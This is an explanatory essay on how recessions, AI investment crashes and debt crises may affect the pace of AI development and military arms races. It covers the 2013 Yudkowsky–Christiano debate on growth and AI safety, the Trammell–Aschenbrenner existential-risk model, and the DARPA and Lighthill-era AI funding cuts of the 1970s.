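# How economic conditions affect the pace of AI development and the risk of military arms races

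## The question and the links between the economy, AI and arms

Economic conditions can change both how fast artificial intelligence (AI) advances and how heavily states arm themselves, because both cost money. Companies and governments developing AI pay for researchers, electricity and, above all, compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. Governments fund their armed forces through taxes and borrowing. The two effects are also linked, because armed forces buy AI.

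It is hard to say whether a weak economy would, on balance, slow AI development or speed it up. When investors lose money, AI companies build fewer data centres, and AI should advance more slowly. But the same hard times may worsen relations between powerful states. If those states then start funding military AI out of fear of each other, military AI, at least, could advance faster than it would in good times. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, an essay on helping wisdom keep pace with technology, Tomasik writes that if slow growth led to wars, and wars led to AI arms races, a weaker economy would bring AI sooner. This conclusion depends on both of those steps, and on the extra government money outweighing whatever private investors withdraw.

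An arms race occurs when rival states increase their military power in response to each other. If two states buy drones only because the price has fallen, they are not in an arms race. In mathematical models of arms races, each side's spending depends on the other's, and the main difficulty in studying real cases is showing that it does.

### Four kinds of economic trouble

"The economy is doing badly" can mean several things, and they do not put pressure on the same people.

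A recession is a broad fall in economic output lasting several months or more. Sales drop in most industries, people lose jobs, and tax receipts fall just as claims for unemployment benefit rise. AI companies suffer too, though perhaps not much if their customers and investors stay confident. A government with good credit can usually borrow enough to get through one. *Debt and National Security Part 1*, from the Washington think tank R Street, describes such borrowing as using future income to meet a present need, and says the danger lies in emergency borrowing that never stops.

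An AI crash is narrower. The value of AI companies falls sharply, and then so does the money available to them. A fall in share prices alone is not enough to show that a crash has happened. *China's AI Bubble Burst*, by the economist Dean Baker (2026), describes a 40% drop over four months in the STAR50, an index that includes most of China's AI and technology companies, at a time when Chinese AI was gaining a larger share of the world market. An AI crash can also occur without a recession, or cause one. *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (Baker, 2026) describes how a crash might spread. Investment in data centres would fall to very little, and people who had been spending more because their shares had risen would cut back. The circular deals through which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another would collapse, leaving somebody with the losses. An AI winter is a period of reduced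 funding for and interest in AI research. Historians usually date the two main ones to the mid-1970s and the late 1980s onward.

In a government debt crisis, the state itself runs short of credit. Lenders come to doubt that it will repay them in full, so they sell its bonds and demand higher interest on new ones. The higher interest makes the debt harder to repay, which gives lenders more reason to doubt. The historian Niall Ferguson (2025) notes in *Ferguson's Law* that this process can become explosive when the interest rate on the debt, after inflation, exceeds the rate of economic growth. For example, a state might have debt equal to one year's output and taxes that cover all its spending except interest. At 4% interest and 1% growth, 100 of debt becomes 104 while 100 of output becomes 101, so debt rises to about 103% of output in a year. At 4% growth, it would stay at 100%.

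That sum also shows why years of slow growth belong on the list, even though output still rises in each of them. An economy growing at 3% a year is 81% larger after two decades, while one growing at 1% is only 22% larger. The slower economy has far less to tax, so a ministry that wants a bigger budget has to take more of it from other ministries.

### Private money and public research

Private AI development depends heavily on capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, in this case mainly data centres, chips and power supply. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, says this spending could reach up to $9 trillion over five years, and lists the capacity of capital markets to finance it as a constraint on the AI race, alongside electricity and chip factories. Companies can fund it from profits, borrow, or sell shares. A slump makes all three harder,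 so one would expect the spending to be procyclical, meaning that it rises in good economic times and falls in bad ones. (Countercyclical spending does the opposite.) Revenue matters even without a slump, because companies can keep multiplying their compute only while the revenue from doing so justifies the cost (*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, 2026).

One measure of what AI systems can do is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon at 80% means that the system succeeds at four in five tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and investment in compute also improves the algorithms. The paper combines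 this model with the observation that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. It follows that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the horizon.

The model excludes by assumption a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. That is a major assumption, but the result still gives a reason to expect that less money means slower progress after a delay. A company that cancels a data centre today will have less computing power than planned only from the date the centre would have opened.

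The opposite could happen in parts of the field, because companies short of compute have more reason to look for efficient methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains would depend more on algorithmic progress if investment disappoints. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) expects that a market correction could shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper, open-source ones. More countries and companies could then compete, even as the most advanced systems improved more slowly.

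A government can choose to spend more on research when private firms spend less. Falling tax receipts push it to cut grants, but a wish to support employment or keep a strategic industry alive pushes it to raise them. Tomasik quotes an online commenter who calls the direction "anyone's guess" and thinks it depends on what caused the slowdown. The commenter seems right, because an AI crash leaves most tax receipts intact unless it spreads, so the state can step in. Bego thinks geopolitical rivalry could press governments to do so. In a debt crisis, the same government may want to help but be unable to borrow.

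Public and private money are not always separate. Ma (2026), in *The AI bust is a growing threat to China's economy*, relays the view that China's president, Xi Jinping, can sustain AI funding only with a strong stock market. Budgets can also affect what kind of research gets done, as well as how much. Tomasik suggests that a country short of money might drop risk analysis as a luxury while continuing to develop the technology.

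### Guns versus butter

The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes personnel, operations, equipment, research and military infrastructure in military spending. The military burden is this spending as a share of a country's economic output.

"Guns versus butter" is economists' shorthand for the choice between military and civilian uses of limited resources. Suppose a country has an annual output of 400 and its government collects 100 in revenue, spending 20 on arms and 80 on schools, pensions and everything else. A recession cuts output to 380 and revenue to 90. The government now has several options.

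| Choice | Arms | Civilian | Borrowing | Military burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recession | 20 | 80 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Protect civilian spending | 10 | 80 | 0 | 2.6% |
| Cut both in proportion | 18 | 72 | 0 | 4.7% |
| Protect arms | 20 | 70 | 0 | 5.3% |
| Borrow to protect both | 20 | 80 | 10 | 5.3% |
| Borrow more and buy more arms | 25 | 80 | 15 | 6.6% |

So a recession can lower the arms budget through lost revenue, or raise it if the government uses weapons orders to create jobs. In the table, the military burden rises from 5.0% to 5.3% even when the government leaves arms spending at 20, only because output has shrunk. Judging whether a state is arming therefore requires looking at the inflation-adjusted amount as well as the share.

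The IMF examined large increases in defence spending across 164 countries since 1946 and found that governments typically financed about two-thirds of the increase through higher deficits. Social spending did not fall on average, but it fell substantially where governments paid for arms mainly by shifting money within their budgets. In wartime it fell in real terms however they raised the money. *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver, 2026) reports that public debt rises by about 7 percentage points of output within three years of the start of a build-up, and by 14 in wartime.

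Borrowing therefore delays the choice between guns and butter, and the interest makes that choice harder. If the imaginary government above borrows 10 every year for ten years at 5%, it will owe 5 a year in interest, a quarter of its original arms budget, even before counting interest on the interest. If worried lenders double the rate, interest will rise to half the original arms budget as old loans fall due and are replaced. Ferguson calls this stage "Less Butter, Fewer Guns". He argues that democracies then tend to cut the armed forces first, because cuts to civilian programmes usually lose politicians more votes. A debt crisis is thus the economic trouble most likely to force military spending down, though a government that feels threatened enough may cut civilian spending or default before it cuts arms.

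### Hostility, and the way back to AI

Arms budgets also depend on how dangerous other states look, which the economy may affect too. Trade gives countries something to lose by fighting. When an economy stagnates, it is harder for one group to gain without another losing, and a government facing angry voters may be tempted to blame another country. These effects suggest that hostility grows in bad economic times. But prosperity also gives countries more money for weapons, and Tomasik observes that as poor countries grow richer, more of them can afford to join a technological arms race.

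A cut in arms spending can affect a rival in different ways. The rival may see an opening for a deal. Ferguson gives America's strained public finances as one reason for it to seek an AI arms-control agreement with China. The rival may also see weakness, and in his earlier paper Ferguson argues that a great power that reduces its defence spending makes aggression easier and more rewarding for its opponents. Much depends on whether the rival already wanted security or territory, and budget figures don't show which.

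States can also compete without buying weapons, for example by limiting which goods and technology, such as advanced chips, can be sold abroad. These export controls can hold a rival back for a time, but Bego argues that they also give it a strong motive to develop its own substitutes.

The last link runs from military demand back to AI, because much of AI is dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. Bego calls the term "somewhat ill-defined" and applies it to technologies ranging from commercial cloud services that armies rely on to targeting software for drones. A military contract can pay for engineers, chips and testing that later improve a civilian product. It can also keep an AI company going after private investors have left. Bego reports that worry about an AI bubble has already led some investors to move money into other sectors, including defence technology, so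 a crash in commercial AI might help military AI.

However, the armed forces may simply take engineers and capital that civilian AI would have used. The IMF found that when military build-ups came with rising public debt, private investment fell, because firms had more trouble raising money. A larger defence budget also does not guarantee a proportionate increase in AI spending. In 35 NATO and European Union countries, about 80% of defence spending goes on running costs such as pay, services and supplies.

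This link turns the chain into a loop. Bego warns that as AI companies work more closely with their own country's armed forces, other countries may trust those companies less and try to separate their own technology from that country's. More distrust can lead to more military demand, whatever the state of the economy by then.

### Telling cause from coincidence

Suppose a country has a recession in one year and doubles its military AI budget in the next. The recession might have caused the increase, either by making the country more hostile to its rivals or by leading the government to create jobs through military spending. But the army might have planned the increase two years earlier, or a rival might have tested a new weapon. The budget rises after the recession in every case, so the timing alone doesn't show the cause. Three questions help to tell these explanations apart.

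Whether a downturn came before a programme should be judged by the date of the government's decision, which often comes long before the money shows up in the accounts. War can also cause a downturn. Balima and colleagues find that output in a country where fighting takes place falls by about 3% at the outset and by roughly 7% within five years. A researcher who saw only a shrinking economy and a growing army might conclude that the downturn had led to the military buildup, when war had caused both.

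Comparing AI funding with similar spending helps show whether a change has a general cause or one specific to AI. If a government cuts AI grants by 20% and cuts physics and chemistry by about as much, a general shortage of money is a good explanation, but if physics and chemistry keep their funding, something about AI itself probably put the funders off. The comparison also works for increases. If military AI spending grows while the rest of the defence budget shrinks, a general build-up cannot be the reason, and the question is why officials singled AI out.

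A military build-up nearly always has more than one possible explanation. According to the IMF, economists who study the effects of government spending have long used military build-ups as evidence because wars and threats often drive them, rather than the state of the domestic economy at the time. Without further evidence, a recession is therefore an unlikely explanation for an arms build-up.

However, applying this last test too strictly can be misleading. A slump might bring to power an aggressive government that threatens its neighbours some years later. The neighbours would then be arming against a threat, as in the rival explanation, but the slump would still be part of the cause. To establish that, a historian would have to show that the slump helped the government gain power and that a milder government would probably not have threatened its neighbours.

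## The 2013 debate on whether slower growth would make AI safer

In June 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, asked on an online forum whether a world whose economy grew 1% a year would be more likely to end up with safe AI than one whose economy grew 4%. He guessed that it would. Paul Christiano, who later helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, replied that the effect was almost certainly tiny, and that growth did far more good by reducing the risk of war.

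Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a well-meaning person should take opportunities to help growth or let them pass. He was not proposing to slow the economy on purpose, which he thought risky and unlikely to achieve much.

### Serial and parallel work

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way while it improves itself, possibly far beyond human ability. To build one, researchers would need a way to give it good goals in the first place and a theory of how it can rewrite itself without those goals drifting. Yudkowsky expected this to take a long sequence of insights, each depending on the one before. Extra people do little to shorten such serial work. He thought people could build an unsafe AI largely in parallel, with many of them working on separate pieces at once, cobbling the pieces together and using computing power where they lacked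 understanding.

Growth brings more researchers and more computing power. Suppose safe AI requires ten insights, reached one after another, that take two years each however many people work on them, while unsafe AI requires 2,000 researcher-years of work that can be split among any number of people. With 100 people building unsafe AI, both jobs take 20 years. In a richer world with 200, unsafe AI arrives after ten years, when the safety researchers have only five of the ten insights. In a poorer world with 50, unsafe AI takes 40 years, and the safety researchers finish 20 years before it arrives.

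The same reasoning can be written as a formula. If each side has *n* researchers, unsafe AI takes *w* researcher-years of shareable work, and safe AI takes *p* researcher-years of shareable work plus *s* years of serial work, then safe AI comes first if *s* + *p*/*n* is less than *w*/*n*. This means that *n* must be smaller than (*w* − *p*)/*s*. Slower growth makes *n* smaller, which helps safe AI come first. But if *s* is zero, the side with less work to do wins whatever the value of *n*, and slower growth only delays the result. One participant in the debate objected on roughly these grounds. Yudkowsky's argument depends on safety work having a large serial part.

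He had also considered the objections that growth gives charities more money and produces more gifted people, some of whom would work on safety. He answered that growth would also send money and talent into AI in general, and that most of that work was leading towards unsafe AI. He said he would rather live in a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 than in one where it was due in 2035.

### Christiano's reply

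Christiano took the argument to rest on five claims:

1. Whether AI turns out Friendly matters more for future welfare than anything else.
2. This will happen quite soon, and the relevant work is already under way.
3. The outcome depends mainly on whether researchers have a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable.
4. Compared with building unsafe AI, the main difficulty in developing that theory is the length of the chain of insights.
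5. An extra 1% of economic activity this year has a noticeable effect on how far AI work proceeds in parallel.

He gave none of these claims more than even odds, and gave all five together less than 1%. Five claims at even odds would have a joint probability of about 3%, so he must have put the typical claim nearer to 40%.

Christiano then guessed at the damage if all five were true. A sustained 1% rise in productivity might make the future 0.1% worse, and a single year of it 0.002% worse. Multiplying 0.002% by a 1% probability gives an expected loss of 0.00002%, or one part in five million. He had no data for either estimate of the damage, but the expected loss would have to be too low by a factor of 5,000 to reach even 0.1%. He expected almost any other effect of growth to outweigh this loss.

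His main example was war. Growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, such as research, teaching and building, but he argued that it speeds up wars and accidents less, and ageing and natural disasters hardly at all. A faster-growing world would therefore go through fewer wars before reaching any given technology. For instance, if a major war has a 1% chance of breaking out each year and advanced AI is 50 years away, the chance of a war before then is 39.5%. If growth brings AI forward by five years, the chance falls to 36.4%, a drop of about three percentage points, which is far larger than one part in five million.

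The calculation holds the yearly risk of war fixed, but growth might raise or lower that risk. Christiano (2013), in *The value of prosperity*, considers a 1% rise in everyone's real income and finds the main benefit in faster progress on things people pay for. He accepts that not everything growth speeds up is good, since some harmful events are by-products of productive activity. Christiano (2014), in *On progress and prosperity*, questions the popular argument that further progress must be very valuable because past progress brought large gains.

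He also doubted that extra researchers would do any harm. He said that when more people work on a dam, nobody expects them to understand it less well by the time it is built. He added that an extra million knowledge workers for one year would matter to AI only if much of the relevant work happened around that year.

### Unpacking a claim into many

Yudkowsky accused Christiano of an "unpacking fallacy". He argued that one can make almost any event look improbable by listing many things that supposedly must happen first and giving each a modest probability. Someone could have done this with the moon landing by including steps that proved unnecessary and leaving out other routes to the same end. Christiano answered that a specific story about the future really is unlikely, even if some unlikely stories come true.

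Yudkowsky's odds were much higher. He gave the first claim between 5:1 and 10:1, or 83% to 91%. He thought the claim about timing was unnecessary, since even a timeline of 80 years would not have made him relax. He treated claims 3 and 4 as a single claim, that safe AI involves problems of insight that don't divide up well, and gave it between 2:1 and 4:1, or 67% to 80%. Given the first claim, he put the odds that growth affects AI work at 10:1 or better. If that last figure is taken as 10:1, his estimates multiply to between 51% and 66%.

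In Christiano's calculation, a probability of that size raises the expected loss from 0.00002% to about 0.001%, which is still very small. So the objection makes Yudkowsky's story much more likely but only slightly more important. Yudkowsky replied that the size of the effect didn't matter unless somebody could name a stronger effect in the opposite direction, and that if AI decides the whole future, today's growth matters only through its effect on AI. He also thought it far from obvious that moderately slower growth leads to world wars.

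But war can also affect AI risk. Christiano expected people trying to win a war to accept a less safe AI or choose a more dangerous line of research. If he was right, Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on slower growth not making war much more likely, which reasoning about serial work cannot establish.

Thirteen years later, some of the five claims have held up better than others. The relevant work is plainly under way, since AI models now help with the research that produces their successors, and its pace plainly depends on money. Nobody can yet say whether AI will decide the future. The part about theory and insight has held up worst. The economist Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that safety research includes getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. All of this uses the same chips as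 the rest of AI development, and testing, at least, looks easy to divide among many people.

Gan's mathematical model includes something like the serial idea. In the model, capability research speeds up as it gets more compute, but the growth rate of safety knowledge depends on the share of compute a lab gives it, not the total amount. If a slump halved a lab's compute and the shares stayed the same, capabilities would advance more slowly while safety knowledge grew about as fast as before. Gan assumes this relationship and does not test it. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

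### Growth and wisdom

Tomasik asked more broadly how wise the world would be when AI arrived. He listed several ways growth might help. It increases trade, which makes people more sympathetic to foreigners and war less likely. It promotes democracy, which gives rival groups a peaceful way to settle disputes. It makes societies more stable and gives people more time to think about the long term. Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks whom Tomasik quotes, notes that prosperity and rising incomes go together with liberal values, stable democracy and peace.

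On the other side, growth speeds up technology and lets more countries compete. Tomasik's example is nuclear weapons, which many African countries are probably too poor to pursue but which slightly richer countries, such as India, Pakistan and Iran, can pursue. Hard times can also lead governments to favour civilian over military spending. Tomasik cites the arms-control expert Steven Pifer, who suggested that a worsening economy might push Russia towards disarmament agreements because it would struggle to pay for costly weapons. But a tight budget might also lead a government to drop risk analysis, so the country could end up with fewer but more dangerous weapons.

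Most of the benefits on Tomasik's list come from being rich, which he points out is different from growing fast. A world that reaches today's income slowly has had longer to adapt to each new technology. He imagines people in the Middle Ages advancing rapidly to the verge of building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but less than they would have over several more centuries. He also gives the counterargument that conditions are fairly good at present and may get worse during a long wait, for instance through a new cold war between the United States and China.

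Much then depends on what determines when AI arrives. Tomasik contrasts a world where AI arrives once annual output reaches a certain level with one where it arrives once cumulative output reaches a certain total, which would happen even if the economy never grew.

| AI arrives when | 4% growth | 1% growth | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual output reaches 200 | After 18 years, with output at 200 | After 70 years, with output at 200 | Never |
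| Cumulative output reaches 3,000 | After 20 years, with output at 220 | After 26 years, with output at 130 | After 30 years, with output at 100 |

If the arrival of AI depends on the level of output, slow growth gives people 52 more years to prepare, and they are just as rich when AI comes. If it depends on cumulative output, slow growth gives them only six more years and leaves them about 40% poorer. Tomasik would prefer faster growth under the cumulative rule if societies gained wisdom only by growing, but he calls that extreme case obviously unrealistic.

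AI development seems to partly fit both rules. Research findings accumulate and survive a slump, which resembles the cumulative rule. But a company cannot train a very large model by spending small sums over many years, because training needs a great deal of compute at once.

### War and the money for research

Shulman also argued that AI progress may depend only weakly on the overall economy, so slow growth could bring AI sooner by causing wars. Yudkowsky's formula doesn't account for this possibility because it is based on the assumption that less growth means fewer people building AI.

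Tomasik quotes two commenters from the 2013 debate. One argued that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost any other influence on it could outweigh economic growth, and that a cold war between the United States and China would slow the economy but greatly speed up research on dual-use technology. The other preferred peace with high growth to war with low growth, partly because companies seemed more likely than a country at war to be satisfied with AI that serves only as a tool.

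The commenter who expected a cold war to speed up research also assumed that states spend far more on research than even multinational companies do, and that people thinking about technology research should think mainly of the US Defense Department rather than Google. That is no longer true for AI. Ferguson's upper figure for AI capital expenditure is $9 trillion over five years, an average of $1.8 trillion a year. The entire US defence budget for 2026 is roughly $1 trillion, and it pays for far more than research. The comparison is rough, since a data centre is not research in the ordinary sense. Even so, if private investors withdrew, a military programme would have to be enormous to replace their spending. A government might instead take over the data centres that companies had already built, which would cost it much less.

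### The Aschenbrenner and Trammell model

In 2019, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a summer research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, brought a formal model to the debate in a draft published under his first name. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019) argues that faster growth may raise the risk of catastrophe at first but improve humanity's chances in the long run. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss. Aschenbrenner later developed the work with the economist Philip Trammell.

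Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a case that leaves out policy. Each level of technology, *A*, carries a hazard rate δ(*A*), which is the chance per year of catastrophe while the world is at that level. Adding up the hazard over all levels gives the total risk:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

Here *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances, and the probability of surviving is e^(−*X*). *Ȧ* is in the denominator because a faster-moving world spends less time at each level of technology. If it spends 100 years at levels with a hazard of 0.1% a year, its chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. If it passes through them in 50 years, the chance is 4.9%. Moving faster helps only if technology eventually becomes very safe, because if the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

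The second part of the model gives a reason why the hazard might fall. A government chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. If *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of potential consumption that people keep, consumption is *Ax* and the hazard is proportional to *A*^α*x*^β. New technology therefore makes the world more dangerous unless people give up some consumption. The model assumes that β is larger than α, so a society can always reduce the danger by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety.

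Whether a richer society will want to spend more on safety depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of welfare whether that person is rich or poor. When γ is above 1, it adds less for the rich. People who already have plenty then care more about staying alive than about consuming more, so society spends a growing share on safety as it gets richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety". Under the model's assumptions, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. The hazard rises while the world is fairly poor and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution first grows and then shrinks as countries get richer.

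In the simulation, γ is 1.5, growth is 2% a year, and today's hazard is about 0.1% a year. The hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. If technology suddenly jumps ten years ahead, the hazard immediately rises to 0.12% a year, which would alarm observers. But the chance of long-term survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world has skipped ten dangerous years.

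In this model, with the same figures, economic trouble lowers the chance of survival if it causes a permanent loss of years of progress. Ten years of complete stagnation, followed by normal growth, would add ten years at an annual hazard of 0.1% and reduce the chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points. If output instead fell 5% below its trend for two years and then recovered completely, the hazard would be slightly lower during those years and the same as before afterwards, so total risk would fall by about 0.01 percentage points.

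### When the assumptions fail

The benefit of faster growth depends on governments responding well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which governments don't respond at all, and the tools and policies that keep technology safe improve on a fixed timetable. The hazard after *t* years is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. The total hazard over all time is finite if technology grows in proportion to the square root of (1 + *t*), but infinite if it grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^1.5, which makes catastrophe certain. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument, because safety insights that take the same number of years however rich the world becomes would also follow a fixed timetable.

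A commenter on the 2019 draft quoted a different complaint from Shulman. The model treats safety policy as a single choice by all of humanity, and he thought this was "assuming away approximately all of the problem". If humanity did choose as one, it would have no nuclear weapons, because it would have no reason to spend anything on fighting itself. Real countries bear the full burden of their own caution but share the benefit with everyone else. Even rich countries may also build dangerous technology because they fear conquest. Rivalry therefore weakens the link between wealth and safety that the model depends on, and an arms race could eliminate it.

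The benefit may also come too late for AI. In the same discussion, one reader asked how the model accounted for Yudkowsky's point about parallel work. Another replied that it didn't, and that if AI arrived within 50 to 100 years, the long-term gains from growth might never arrive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the related possibility that people will fix the values of a very powerful AI before they realise that growth is adding to the danger, and that the AI may then not take the necessary precautions.

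The arguments so far concern danger from existing technology. If the danger comes from developing new technology instead, speed may bring no benefit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a deadly one. Drawing faster only brings the deadly ball sooner. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations, this kind of hazard is proportional to *Ȧ*^ζ, where *Ȧ* is the speed of development. Without any policy response, faster progress reduces total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and increases it if ζ is above 1. For example, if doubling the speed of development quadruples the yearly hazard, the world faces four times the hazard for half as long, so total risk doubles.

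A good policy response makes faster progress safe in more cases. Once society has started to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration reduces total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the simulation's values of β and γ, that limit is 5. The result depends on the convenient assumption that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own.

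Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, faster growth adds to the risk from new technology if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

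It therefore matters how much of the danger comes from existing technology. In 2020 Trammell guessed that halting growth would cut a hazard of 1% per century only to about 0.8%, because most of it came from existing sources such as nuclear weapons and climate instability. AI may be very different. Gan separates the danger of having a model in the world, which adds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability rises and not on how fast. On this view, slowing down increases the total danger from existing models without reducing the danger from training, so only safety research done in the extra time can make the delay worthwhile.

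In Gan's scenario, which uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if a leading lab develops AI at full speed. The chance falls to about 8% if the lab first spends several months on safety research alone, then follows its original path up to a year late, with all its spare compute going to safety. This assumes that safety research is productive enough. The plan works partly because the lab's compute keeps growing while it waits. After a year it has four times as much, so it can repeat its original capability research with an eighth of its compute instead of half. A slump could cause an equally long delay without supplying the extra compute, and a company short of money might well cut its safety research.

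## AI funding cuts in 1973–74 and the US military programme of 1983–1993

Politicians and officials made most of the decisions behind the AI funding cuts of 1973–74 before the US recession of November 1973 to March 1975 began. That recession is the first that might be blamed for an AI winter, because most accounts start the first AI winter at about the same time.

AI research then depended heavily on the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, renamed DARPA in 1972. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*, repeats a report that the agency spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. The agency required little in return for its funding. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), one MIT computing project spent about a third of its $2.3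 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

### Decisions made before the recession

On 19 November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed a defence bill containing the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Senator Mike Mansfield thought the department was out of control and should stick to its main business. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's later AI programme, write that Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but that the department kept the policy changes it had already made to comply. Haigh dates the restriction to 1973, which would put it close to the recession, but the National Research Council cites the 1969 law by number.

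Lawrence Roberts, who became head of DARPA's computing office in 1969, recalled that the amendment created a lot of paperwork. It also pushed his office to fund more development and less research, because development was easier to defend.

In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain and mind, and attempts to join the two by building robots with general abilities. He saw some success in automation and modelling, but considered the robots a failure. His main technical complaint was "combinatorial explosion". A program that plans ten steps ahead, with ten options at each step, has ten billion sequences to consider. With 20 options at each step, it has about ten trillion, so methods that worked on a table of toy blocks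 were no use in a busy street.

The British government used Lighthill's report as grounds for ending support for AI at most universities. According to Haigh, the council had commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. The decision grew out of a dispute about one laboratory and its promises, and Lighthill wrote the report while the British economy was booming.

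Historians disagree about whether the Lighthill report mattered in the United States. The National Research Council found that the report led the Defense Department to set up its own panel, and that the two reviews together moved DARPA money from robotics to work with a military purpose. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran DARPA's computing office, said that the report "didn't affect this country".

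| Date | Event | US economy |
|---|---|---|
| November 1969 | Congress passes the Mansfield Amendment | Last weeks of an expansion |
| 1970 | DARPA funding, after inflation, begins a six-year fall | Recession until November |
| July 1972 | Lighthill finishes his report | Expansion |
| 1973 | The Science Research Council publishes it | Expansion until November |
| 1973–74 | DARPA cuts some academic AI projects | Recession from November 1973 |
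| 1975 | George Heilmeier becomes director of DARPA | Recession ends in March |
| 1976 | DARPA's speech programme ends without a successor | Expansion |

### What the recession could have added

Robert Fossum, who became DARPA's director in 1977, told Congress in 1981 that the agency's inflation-adjusted funding had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976. The fall therefore began about three years before the 1973 recession. An earlier recession lasted from December 1969 to November 1970, but the Mansfield Amendment came before that one too, and funding kept falling during the expansion that followed. Robert Kahn, an engineer who later helped design the internet's protocols, joined DARPA in 1972 to run a new programme, which Congress eliminated almost immediately.

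Inflation is a more plausible economic cause of the cuts than the recession. US consumer prices rose by nearly half between 1970 and 1976, so an agency whose budget stayed the same in dollars would have lost almost a third of its purchasing power without a vote to cut it. Congress could have raised budgets to compensate, but it had little wish to do so during the years of Vietnam and Watergate.

Policy changed most sharply under George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who became director just as the recession was ending. At the start of the decade, about 60% of the computing office's money had gone to basic research and 40% to applied research. Under Heilmeier those shares roughly reversed. He put six questions to anyone proposing a project, including what was new about it, how to measure success and what the milestones were. None of the six was about whether the country could afford the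 work. When researchers told him that AI was too complicated to explain to outsiders, he studied it himself, and often concluded that their projects were too unfocused to fund. He thought the researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon".

DARPA's speech programme supports the same conclusion. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech, and he hoped to fund five more. The initial commitment covered the whole recession. In 1976, when the economy was recovering, DARPA declined to fund the second five years. By then researchers and officials were arguing over whether the systems had passed their tests, because nobody had fully settled beforehand how to run the tests.

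The size of the 1973–74 cuts is unclear. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled talk at DARPA of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their $2-million-a-year contracts to almost nothing. He blamed his colleagues, who had promised too much in one proposal and felt they couldn't promise less in the next. Yet the National Research Council concludes that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much, and that the main change was a growing demand for interim reports and tangible results. Both accounts can be right if DARPA cut a few large projects sharply and spared the rest.

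So the recession probably did not cause the cuts. It may have made them harder to reverse, but the computing office's budget did not follow the economy afterwards either. The budget stagnated under Heilmeier while the economy recovered, then rose from a low in 1979 to $82 million in 1982, through two recessions.

### More researchers, poorer laboratories

Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. It then grew by roughly 23% a year, through the recession and the supposed winter, to about 3,500 members by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also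 became steadily more common in books during the decade.

Membership, though, measures interest, which takes little commitment. SIGART's bulletin later divided American AI into a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and a scattering of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Haigh's figures count someone in the last group the same as an MIT professor with a robot and a large computer. If funding had fallen by a fifth while membership grew as it did, the money per member would have dropped by more than 70%, and the membership figures would have been the same. The figures are also of little use for judging what happened in Britain, where the cuts were deepest.

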